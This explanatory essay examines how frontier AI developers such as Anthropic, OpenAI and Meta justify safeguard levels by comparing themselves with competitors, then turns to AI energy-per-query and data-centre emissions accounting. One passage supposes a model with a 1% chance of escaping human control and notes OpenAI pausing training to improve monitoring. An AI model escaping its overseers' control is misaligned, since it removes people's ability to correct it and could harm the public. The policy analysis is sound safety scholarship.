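Suppose that AI progress used to run at 10 units a year, and that people working without AI would now manage only 4 because the remaining problems are harder. If they still manage 10 with AI, then AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but no faster than it was before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this case would not cross the threshold.

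The company's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect that. The baseline suits this purpose. It would be a poor way to measure how much AI research already depends on AI, because it could show no dependence even if removing AI would cut progress by more than half.

### What Anthropic must do when it relies on marginal risk

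Williams and colleagues trace how Anthropic has widened its use of competitors as a baseline. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The stated reason was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

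In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which had previously committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping or improving its current protections against misuse of its models for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

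In return, the new policy requires Anthropic to be more open about absolute risk. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that analyses the absolute risk remaining from each threat after safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

Further duties apply if Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then explain:

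- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building better ones
- what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation

If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company) must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

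These rules address the main fault of the moving baseline, since a reader would learn the total risk as well as the increment. But they are procedural, so the board and the trust could still approve a high absolute risk, and Anthropic itself decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The policy commits the company to delaying development if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. If a competitor has a similar model and weak safeguards, which is when a company is most likely to argue from marginal risk, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

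### Why compare with a competitor at all?

Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and one company's model has no safeguards. A criminal who wants help will use that one. On these assumptions, strict safeguards at the other four companies have no benefit. They don't prevent the crime, and they turn away students, doctors and security researchers whose questions look suspicious.

Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument about AI development. If a careful company paused development to work on safety while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models and some of its influence on policy. Its pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

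Companies have an obvious commercial motive for believing this argument, since safeguards cost money and delay releases. That doesn't make it wrong, since a release decision does call for a comparison with what people would use instead. But the argument depends on facts about the other models and their users that companies are poorly placed to establish.

### When lowering safeguards leaves total risk unchanged

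Williams and colleagues break the company's task into three steps: establishing that the rival's model is as capable as the company believes, that the rival's safeguards are as weak as it believes, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not increase total harm.

A model's abilities are difficult to judge even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company will know less about a rival's model, for which it may have only published test scores that used different methods or made the product look better than it is. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret. Overestimating a rival's abilities or underestimating its safeguards leads a company to lower its own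 protections too far, and competitive pressure encourages both errors.

Even with perfect information, the total stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three: criminals must know about the unguarded model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and using two unguarded models together must be no more useful to them than using one. The researchers consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models have different strengths that a criminal could combine.

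An invented case shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Sixty know about a rival's unguarded model and can run it, while the other 40 know only a famous chatbot, which refuses them. If the chatbot's developer drops its safeguards on the grounds that "the capability is already available", the number of people who get help rises from 60 to 100, because the capability was previously available only to the first 60.

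How often attackers switch to a less guarded model probably depends on who they are. A professional group will quickly find the model with the weakest safeguards, but a lone teenager may not, and may lack the hardware to run a large open model. Switching also gets easier as more companies offer unguarded models through ordinary websites, so the argument for matching a rival could be wrong this year and better in two years.

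The competitor baseline works much worse for accidents. People who get bad medical advice from a chatbot, or encouragement in a suicidal crisis, use the model they already have rather than seeking out the most dangerous one. Suppose one company has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million, while another has 50 million users and, with better safeguards, harms one in 5 million. Each harms 10 people. If the second company adopts the first one's standards, it will harm 50 people and the total will triple from 20 to 60, even though the second company has only matched its competitor.

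Risks from an AI system acting on its own also add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. A second such model nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and two escaped systems could make each other more harmful. In August 2026 OpenAI responded to this kind of risk by pausing one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run of that type on hold while it improved its monitoring and security. Its stated reasons did not include what other companies were doing.

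### Harm with several sufficient causes

The competitor baseline has a deeper problem when several companies' models would each be enough to cause the harm. Williams and colleagues illustrate it with a worker who works at five asbestos mines over his career. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. None of the mines protects him, and he falls ill.

Each mining company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even without its contribution, because the other four exposed him as well. Each company's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although the five exposures together caused his fatal disease. No company could have saved him by taking precautions alone, but four together could have, since one exposure would not have been enough to make him ill.

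Under the companies' test, which lawyers call "but-for" causation, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Some legal systems set the test aside when several parties contribute to a harm, and courts there could hold all the mines liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, for example when someone uses several models to make sexual images of a person without consent. A company that had recognised a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them to match a rival would also struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

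Meta's threshold is a but-for test, which a model meets only if the catastrophe would not happen without it. If three companies' models could each help a terrorist obtain the same weapon, removing any one model would not prevent the attack, so none would "uniquely enable" it. The test correctly reflects that no company could prevent the attack alone, but it gives the companies no reason to prevent it together by all keeping their safeguards.

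### A race to the bottom

The same logic can pull safety standards down over time toward those of the least careful developer. Suppose five companies block 95% of dangerous requests and a sixth releases a similar model that blocks 50%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the five could each move to just above 50% if they could argue that the total risk would not meaningfully rise. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would keep them from falling below 50%, but they would go from letting through 5% of dangerous requests to letting through nearly 50%.

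The decline can also be gradual, as in the ten-release calculation, when each company makes a small reduction that it can defend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" and has suggested that companies harmonise their practices.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that explain why they use a competitor baseline, also want rules that would make it less necessary. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety case, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If every developer had to meet the same standard, no company could point to a careless rival. Both companies reserve the right to adapt while no such standard exists.

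### Trains and the EU Code of Practice

Other industries use existing systems as a baseline without the same result. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

GAMAB and the competitor baseline both compare a new system with existing ones, but GAMAB uses the best current practice, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. An AI company that compares itself with a careless rival uses one of the worst current examples. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

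When a new signalling system replaces an old one and is no more dangerous, the change can't raise the railway's total risk. But a new AI model usually joins the models already in use. If ten companies each released an equally risky model, and the risks were independent and small, the total risk would be about ten times that of one model, even though every model had passed an "at least as good" test. A GAMAB rule for AI would therefore need to cover the total risk as well as each model's, or apply only where one model replaces another.

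European AI law has not settled whether a company may use other companies' models as a baseline. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, separates security measures, which protect a model's weights from theft, from safety measures, which limit what the model does. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 of the code appears to let companies take open models into account when they decide on security, but it is less clear whether they may use competitors as a baseline for safety.

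Open models are a better baseline for judging security against model theft than for judging safety measures. A thief gains little by stealing a model if he can legally download an equally capable one. But safety measures also protect ordinary users, who can be harmed by a model's dangerous advice even if an unguarded model is available elsewhere.

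## Energy per task: an AI answer against a web search or a person's work

People put AI's energy use in perspective by comparing it with a web search, a human writer or a kitchen oven. Any such comparison needs a functional unit, the amount of service for which energy use is compared, such as one answered question. It also needs a boundary, the list of equipment and activities whose energy counts. Changing either can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

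### Prompts, answers and finished jobs

Most published figures use the prompt as the functional unit because companies can easily count prompts. But the amount of service per prompt varies. One person may need three prompts to get a usable answer, while another assigns an AI agent an afternoon's worth of programming in a single prompt.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a visa rule applies to her. She can run three web searches and read for six minutes, or ask a chatbot once and read for two. Assume the data centre uses 0.04 watt-hours (Wh) per search and 0.3 Wh per chatbot answer, and her laptop draws 50 watts.

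| Functional unit and boundary | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot relative to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, data centre only | 0.04 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 7.5 times |
| One answered question, data centre only | 0.12 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 2.5 times |
| One answered question, with the laptop | 5.1 Wh | 2.0 Wh | 0.4 times |

In the last row, the chatbot uses less energy only because she spends less time at the laptop, and the saving is real only if she then closes it. If she checks the chatbot's answer by running the three searches anyway, the total rises to about 7 Wh, which is more than searching alone. The importance of the user's own machine has long been known in this field. Hölzle (2008), then a Google executive, wrote that a personal computer uses more energy during a search than Google does to answer it.

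### Where "ten times a web search" came from

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses ten times the energy of a Google search comes from dividing 3 Wh by 0.3 Wh. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) traced both numbers in *Misinformation by Omission*. The 0.3 Wh figure is from a Google blog post of January 2009. The 3 Wh figure is from a 2023 article by the researcher Alex de Vries, and goes back to a remark by John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, who told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Hennessy was talking about cost rather than energy. Since the 3 Wh figure is 0.3 Wh multiplied by his ten, citing it as evidence for the tenfold ratio is circular.

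Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) points to another source for the 3 Wh figure, a February 2023 estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis did not rely on Hennessy's ratio, but it assumed that a typical query produces 2,000 tokens of output, or about 1,500 words. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens, newer chips and a somewhat smaller model, and estimated 0.3 Wh. The old figure had spread widely by then, and 53 of the 100 news articles that Luccioni and colleagues checked repeated either the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold claim.

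The search figure was even older. *Estimating the Increase in Emissions caused by AI-augmented Search* (2024) updated it by assuming that hardware had become 6.7 times as efficient and that data centre cooling had improved slightly, which gave about 0.04 Wh. The table divides each chatbot estimate by both search figures.

| Chatbot estimate | Wh | Divided by 2009 search (0.3 Wh) | Divided by updated search (0.04 Wh) |
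|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | 3 | 10 | 75 |
| Google, median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, typical GPT-4o query, 2025 | 0.3 | 1 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query, June 2025 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 8.5 |

Most of the tenfold difference remains when both the chatbot and search figures are updated, but the claim looks false if only the chatbot figure is. However, the 0.04 Wh is an extrapolation that assumes a search still involves the same work as in 2009. Luccioni and colleagues note that search engines now use language models too, and Epoch AI thinks today's figure for a search could be lower or higher than 0.3 Wh. The ratio for a plain chatbot answer is therefore uncertain, but even a tenfold difference is a small amount of energy. If a search uses 0.04 Wh, using ten times as much adds 0.36 Wh, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about two minutes.

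The search and chatbot estimates also cover different stages of work. Google's 2009 figure included work done before the search started, such as building the index, according to eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims*. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is training the model, which none of the chatbot estimates in the table is known to include.

### What the per-prompt figures include

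Google's figure has the clearest boundary. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured energy use on the company's own machines. Of the 0.24 Wh, AI chips used 0.14, the processors and memory around them 0.06, idle machines kept ready for a surge in demand 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02. The figure would have been 0.10 Wh if it had included only active chips in Google's most efficient data centres. Many benchmarks of AI energy use have a similarly narrow scope.

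| Estimate | Idle machines | Cooling | Training | Hardware manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 0.24 Wh | Yes | Yes | No | In the emissions figure only |
| Epoch AI, 0.3 Wh | Not separately | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's number comes from one sentence in a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Altman did not explain how the number was calculated, and it is plausible mainly because it agrees with the other two.

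Including training energy can roughly double the estimate. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Whether to include that share depends on the decision. A person deciding whether to send one more message can ignore it, because the developer has already trained the model and another message doesn't require more training. A government estimating chatbots' total energy use has to count it, because companies train models to serve those messages.

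Emissions estimates also depend on whether a company gets credit for the clean power it buys. With that credit, Google's figure is 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, which combines greenhouse gases by their warming effect) per median prompt. About a third of this comes from sources other than electricity, mainly making the hardware. Using the average emissions of the grids where Google's data centres operate would raise the electricity part from about 0.023 to 0.083 grams.

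#### The median prompt

Google's "median" energy per prompt is easy to misread because it is one model's average. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model that serves the Gemini app, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that handles the middle prompt.

Suppose that of 100 prompts, 60 go to a small model that averages 0.2 Wh, 30 to a larger one that averages 1 Wh, and 10 to a reasoning model that averages 10 Wh. The median by Google's method is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 1.42 Wh. Multiplying the median by 100 gives 20 Wh, but the prompts used 142 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median so that a few very demanding prompts would not distort the picture of typical use. The median is therefore useful to a typical user but unsuitable for estimating total energy use.

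The figure also applies only to the time it was measured. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Epoch AI makes a good case that 3 Wh was too high for ChatGPT, but it would have been too low for Gemini in May 2024.

### Reasoning, video and agents

All three low estimates are for short text answers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates for different tasks and adjusts them to a common boundary, which includes servers and cooling but leaves out idle machines, training and hardware manufacture.

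| Task | Central estimate | Range | Relative to a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63–13 | 3.6 times |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 | 14 times |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 | 360 times |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 | 440 times |

The tenfold claim is too high for short answers if a search uses 0.3 Wh, but too low for reasoning models. At 4.7 Wh, a reasoning answer uses 16 times as much energy as a search by the 2009 figure and nearly 120 times as much by the updated one. Long inputs increase energy use further, and *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 Wh for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 tokens of input and a lot of reasoning.

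The energy figures for reasoning, video and coding-agent tasks are the least certain in the field. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from one modelling study. The video estimates come from open models, because no company has published measurements for its leading video system. The figure for a coding-agent task comes from one man's records.

In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes his use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over eight weeks in 2026 he typed 1,138 prompts, which set off about 14,000 calls to the model. The model processed 3.2 billion tokens and used an estimated 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh). At the usual rates for chat prompts, 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh. About 96% of the agent's tokens came from re-reading its own earlier work, which takes less energy than processing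 new text. Nobody outside the companies knows how much less, so Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25% of the energy of new text, and that assumption accounts for much of the range in his result.

Counting sessions instead of prompts doesn't solve the problem. Hausfather's median session used around 600 Wh, while a similar estimate by Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, put the median session in his own logs at about 41 Wh. Their sessions contained very different amounts of work. A useful comparison would use the same job for each method, such as writing a program that passes a given set of tests, and count all the energy used to finish it, including failed attempts.

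### A page written by a person

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, compared the emissions from making a finished product. They found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e than a person when writing a page, and 310 to 2,900 times less when making an image.

The estimate for a human writer starts from the average American's emissions of about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, and an assumed writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a writers' magazine attributed to Mark Twain. At that speed, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes and accounts for about 1,400 grams. The figure for an Indian writer is 180 grams, because India emits far less per person.

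For ChatGPT, the paper adds 1.84 grams for training to an informal estimate of 0.38 grams per query, for a total of 2.2 grams. The training figure assumes that OpenAI retrained the model every month and spreads the emissions from each training over 300 million queries. The paper reports that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less than the American, but the American's 1,400 grams divided by 2.2 is about 640, so the reported ratio seems to be based on one query producing more than a page.

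Tomlinson and colleagues used the same method for images. They divided a typical price for an illustration ($200) by a typical hourly rate ($62.50) to get 3.2 hours of work. They estimated that an American emits 5,500 grams in that time, while the AI emits about 2 grams to make an image.

#### The writer goes on living

A writer who has ChatGPT write a page still heats her home and eats dinner. The 1,400 grams attributed to her writing is a share of emissions that will happen anyway, so using AI does not avoid them.

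Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, defend the method. They argue that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life and pays a salary that supports all of it, so environmental accounts should treat labour in the same way. They also narrowed the human footprint, counting only home electricity for energy and only emissions from electricity for carbon. Compared with a medium-sized open model, the person's energy use, carbon emissions, water use and financial cost were 40 to 150 times as high in the United States and 3.4 to 16 times as high in India.

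Their defence works for attributional accounting, which assigns a share of existing emissions to a product or activity, but not for consequential accounting, which estimates how a decision changes total emissions. When applied to decisions, the method makes almost anything that saves time appear to lower emissions. By this method, walking three miles in an hour would emit 1,700 grams, while driving an electric car the same distance in nine minutes would emit about 560, including the driver's share. That difference isn't a climate reason to drive instead of walking.

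A consequential comparison of the writing task would be:

change in emissions = AI's emissions − emissions from equipment no longer in use + emissions from what the person does with the saved time

The equipment is mostly a computer. Tomlinson and colleagues also give figures for the computer, so readers can rerun their comparison with a smaller figure for the human. The ratios below assume that one query produces one page.

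| What counts on the human side | CO2e per page | Relative to ChatGPT's 2.2 g |
|---|---|---|
| A share of an American's total emissions | 1,400 g | 640 times |
| A share of an Indian's total emissions | 180 g | 82 times |
| A desktop computer for 50 minutes | 72 g | 33 times |
| A laptop for 50 minutes | 27 g | 12 times |
| Nothing, because the laptop stays on | 0 g | AI adds 2.2 g |

AI still comes out ahead if the writer switches off her laptop, but by a factor of 12 instead of several hundred. In an office, where she would probably start on the next task, the last row is the most realistic. What she does with the saved time could easily matter more than either the laptop or the AI. For example, driving a typical American petrol car one mile emits about 400 grams of CO2.

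Newer energy figures also change the AI side of the comparison. A laptop drawing 75 watts uses about 63 Wh in 50 minutes, roughly 180 times as much as a short chat answer and 13 times as much as an answer from a reasoning model. But an agent that used 150 Wh to research and revise the page would consume more than twice as much as the laptop. In software development, human work may already have the smaller footprint. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) mentions earlier research by the same group, which found that language models probably emit about ten times as much CO2 as manual development on comparable tasks.

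All these comparisons assume that the AI replaces a person. Tomlinson himself told UC Irvine (2023) that the result depends on this: "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck." A chatbot used to correct spelling replaces a spellchecker, and a picture generated for a joke may not replace anything.

### Ovens, televisions and a billion users

Altman compared an average query to running an oven for a little over one second. Google compared its median prompt to less than nine seconds of television. Ovens and televisions aren't alternatives to a chatbot, but these comparisons put its energy use in familiar units and help people decide where to save energy. Ostrovsky estimates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%, so a person who worries about her own footprint and uses only a free chatbot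 could probably save more energy elsewhere.

The same kind of comparison supports different advice for a heavy user of agents. Hausfather used about 3 kWh on an average day of coding with agents, more than two refrigerators use in a day. At that rate, he would use 1,100 kWh a year, about a tenth of an average American household's electricity and more than a typical electric clothes dryer uses. The resulting emissions would still be only about 2% of the average American's.

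If every household's electricity use rises by 1%, total household use also rises by 1%, so critics who reply that billions of queries add up haven't shown that the share is large. A better objection is that we can infer little about total electricity use from the typical chatbot user, because most of the electricity could go to a minority of users with agents, to businesses whose use never appears on a household's account, or to training.

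In Bahi's arithmetic, total demand depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If a billion people each use 24 Wh of AI a day, the average demand is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Twenty short answers, each equivalent to about a second of oven use, and three reasoning answers per person per day would take slightly less than that. If ten agent tasks replaced the three reasoning answers and the short answers stayed the same, demand would reach about 63 gigawatts, close to the average that the research firm Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026.

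## Total electricity and emissions: AI against other industries and a grid without it

Estimates of AI's total electricity use usually start from data centres, buildings full of servers that run AI along with email, video, banking and everything else online. Most people in this debate use energy statistics from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 report, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gave 485 TWh for 2025, a rise of 17%, and projected about 950 TWh for 2030.

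Those totals cover all computing. The IEA also tracks "AI-focused" data centres, whose electricity use grew by 50% in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, expects use at these sites to triple by 2030 while use at conventional ones rises by 40%. We can work backwards from these figures. If A is the AI-focused use in 2025:

3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

This gives about 170 TWh, or 35% of the total, though rounding in the published figures could move it by 10 TWh either way. If electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, those sites account for roughly four-fifths of that year's increase in data-centre electricity. The split is approximate because conventional sites run some AI and AI-focused sites can do other work.

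### Small beside the world, large beside a country

The table compares data-centre electricity with several baselines. The world totals come from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, which reports IEA figures.

| Electricity use | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 (485 TWh) | World electricity use (28,200 TWh) | 1.7% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 (about 170 TWh) | World electricity use | 0.6% |
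| Increase in data-centre use, 2025 (about 70 TWh) | Increase in world electricity use (about 820 TWh) | 8.5% |
| All data centres, 2030 (about 950 TWh) | Japan's total use | Slightly more |
| Google, 2025 (43 TWh) | Greece's total use, 2024 (48 TWh) | 90% |

People can play down the problem by citing either of the first two rows, or raise the alarm by citing either of the last two. The third row is the most useful for planning power stations, because planners have to build for the increase. Data centres are not the main cause of that increase, however. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) lists industry, household appliances and commercial buildings as the main sources of growth.

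Data centres also cluster, so a small share of the world's electricity can be a large share of one region's. In 2024 they used about 540 kWh per resident in the United States and less than 1 kWh per resident in Africa. The IEA expects the US figure to exceed 1,200 kWh by 2030. These figures are based on where the servers are, not where their users are, and someone in Lagos may be using a server in Virginia.

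Counting planned data centres can make the local share look even larger. According to *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. But the IEA expects that some projects now in developers' plans will never go ahead. A grid operator should take the 50 gigawatts of requests seriously, but quoting the figure as a forecast would be a mistake.

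### Comparing AI with aviation or steel

IEA analysts estimate in RiEnergia that generating electricity for data centres emits about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Aviation emits about a billion tonnes and steelmaking well over two billion. Data centres therefore emit less than a fifth as much as aviation and less than a tenth as much as steelmaking, and AI accounts for only part of data centre emissions.

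A fair comparison uses the same year for both figures. Dividing data centres' projected electricity use in 2030 by the world's use in 2025 gives 3.4%, while using 2030 for both gives 2.8%.

Both sides also need the same kind of energy. Aeroplanes run on jet fuel, so by electricity alone data centres would look vastly bigger than aviation. Mixing up electricity and energy is an easy mistake to make. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that data centres would consume about 3% of global energy by 2030, but the IEA's 3% was a share of electricity. The share of all the energy that reaches final users would be under 1%. (That measure flatters heavy electricity users a little, because it leaves out energy that power stations lose as heat.)

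The figure of 180 million tonnes covers running data centres but not making the servers or constructing the buildings. Emissions from the suppliers and the rest of the value chain of Alphabet, Google's parent company, were 15.9 million tonnes in 2025, more than the 15.1 million from its electricity even before any credit for buying clean power. A comparison that includes manufacturing for AI should also include aircraft manufacturing and jet fuel refining for aviation. A full life-cycle total for data centres would include some of the steel industry's emissions, so adding the two industries' totals would count those emissions twice.

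Even with all of this held constant, the two industries deliver different services. A flight to Madrid and a month of chatbot use have no common functional unit, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but can't show whether AI is wasteful.

### Sharing out emissions or measuring a change

The comparison between ChatGPT and a human writer depended on whether the accounting was attributional (dividing up existing emissions) or consequential (estimating how a decision changes the total). Attributional shares add up to the total if everyone uses the same rules. A consequential analysis of a data centre compares total emissions if it is built with total emissions if it is not.

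For electricity, attributional accounting usually uses the grid's average emissions, which are its total emissions divided by its total output. Consequential accounting needs marginal emissions, which come from the power stations that produce more because demand has risen. The two figures can differ widely because grid operators generally already run wind, solar and nuclear plants as much as they can, and turn gas or coal plants up and down to meet demand.

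Suppose a grid produces 10 TWh a year, with 8 TWh from hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants and 2 TWh from gas. Gas power emits 400 grams of CO2 per kWh and the rest emits almost none. The grid emits 800,000 tonnes a year, an average of 80 grams per kWh. A new data centre then uses 1 TWh a year. The dams and nuclear plants are already at full output, so all the extra power comes from gas.

| | Before | After |
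|---|---|---|
| Clean power | 8 TWh | 8 TWh |
| Gas power | 2 TWh | 3 TWh |
| Total emissions | 800,000 tonnes | 1,200,000 tonnes |
| Average emissions | 80 g/kWh | 109 g/kWh |

The data centre's emissions are 109,000 tonnes when calculated with the new average, but the grid's emissions have risen by 400,000 tonnes, nearly four times as much. The other 291,000 tonnes are attributed to existing customers, whose electricity use has not changed.

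The 109,000-tonne figure would suit a table that ranks every customer on the grid by the same rule. A council deciding whether to permit the data centre should use the 400,000-tonne figure, and should also consider what the developer would do if it refused. Refusal would avoid 400,000 tonnes of emissions if the project were then abandoned, but it would raise world emissions by 500,000 tonnes if the developer built the same data centre in a region that runs on coal, at perhaps 900 grams per kWh.

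The marginal figure also changes over time. In the first year, the grid can only run its existing gas plants harder. Over twenty years, steady demand from the data centre might lead to a new wind farm, gas plant or reactor. The long-run effect could be much lower than 400 grams per kWh, or higher if the grid keeps an old coal plant open. Marginal emissions are the right quantity for a decision, but they are harder to measure than the average because nobody can observe the grid that would have existed without the data centre.

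### One company's emissions under two methods

Companies mostly report emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Since 2015, it has required them to report emissions from purchased electricity and heat, called "Scope 2", in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, so a company that buys certificates from a wind farm can count an equal amount of its electricity as emitting nothing.

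The accounting firm EY reviewed Alphabet's figures for 2025, and EY's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* contains both.

| Region | Location-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Market-based (million tonnes CO2e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | −93% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | −88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | −89% |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | −16% |
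| World | 15.15 | 2.82 | −81% |

The choice of method changes Alphabet's total by a factor of more than five, and it changes which region has the highest emissions. North America has by far the highest location-based emissions, but Asia Pacific accounts for two-thirds of the market-based total because Alphabet's clean-power purchases do little to lower the figure there.

Alphabet also reports that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable power. It can report this alongside 2.8 million tonnes of emissions because the percentage divides its worldwide renewable electricity for the year by its worldwide consumption, so a surplus on one continent can cover a shortage on another. The percentage also counts renewable power that was already in the local grid.

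Google's headline figure uses the accounting method that gives the lower result. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, wrote that operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 while electricity demand grew by 37%. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), covering the same report, led with record greenhouse gas emissions. Both can be true because the operational figure excludes the supply chain, where emissions grew by 25%, and is lowered by Google's purchases of clean power.

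A member of the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, objected to that credit, telling Computer Weekly that Google used market-based figures to "obscure real emissions". The complaint is fair about headlines but less so about the accounts, since the 2025 figures give both market-based and location-based totals. Both methods are attributional, so neither total measures the real effect of Alphabet's electricity use, which is how much less the world would have emitted if Alphabet had not built its data centres.

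The invented data centre shows how much market-based figures can differ from that effect. In each row below, it has bought certificates for 1 TWh of clean power, enough to report zero emissions if the certificates only have to match its total use over a year.

| Where the certificates come from | Reported emissions | Change in total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| A dam that was already running | 0 | +400,000 tonnes |
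| A new wind farm elsewhere, half of whose output replaces gas and half other clean power | 0 | +200,000 tonnes |
| A new local wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, replacing only gas | 0 | 0 |

EY's report also describes a double-counting problem. Customers without certificates should use a "residual mix", the grid's average after removing power that others have claimed, but comprehensive figures for this exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, one company can claim a wind farm's output while its neighbours use a grid average that still includes it.

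### Rewriting the electricity rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising these rules. Its proposal would keep both methods but tighten the market-based one. Large organisations would have to match their electricity use with clean power hour by hour instead of over a year, so solar power generated at noon could no longer cover a server running at midnight. The clean power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. Where no residual mix exists, companies would have to treat unmatched electricity as fossil power.

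GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Many respondents feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Others wanted the rules to go further and accept only claims linked to newer projects. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. In the table above, hourly matching and delivery rules might disqualify the distant wind farm but not the old dam, which can supply the same grid at any hour. Only a requirement for new projects would disqualify the dam, and even a new wind farm doesn't reduce emissions if somebody would have built it anyway.

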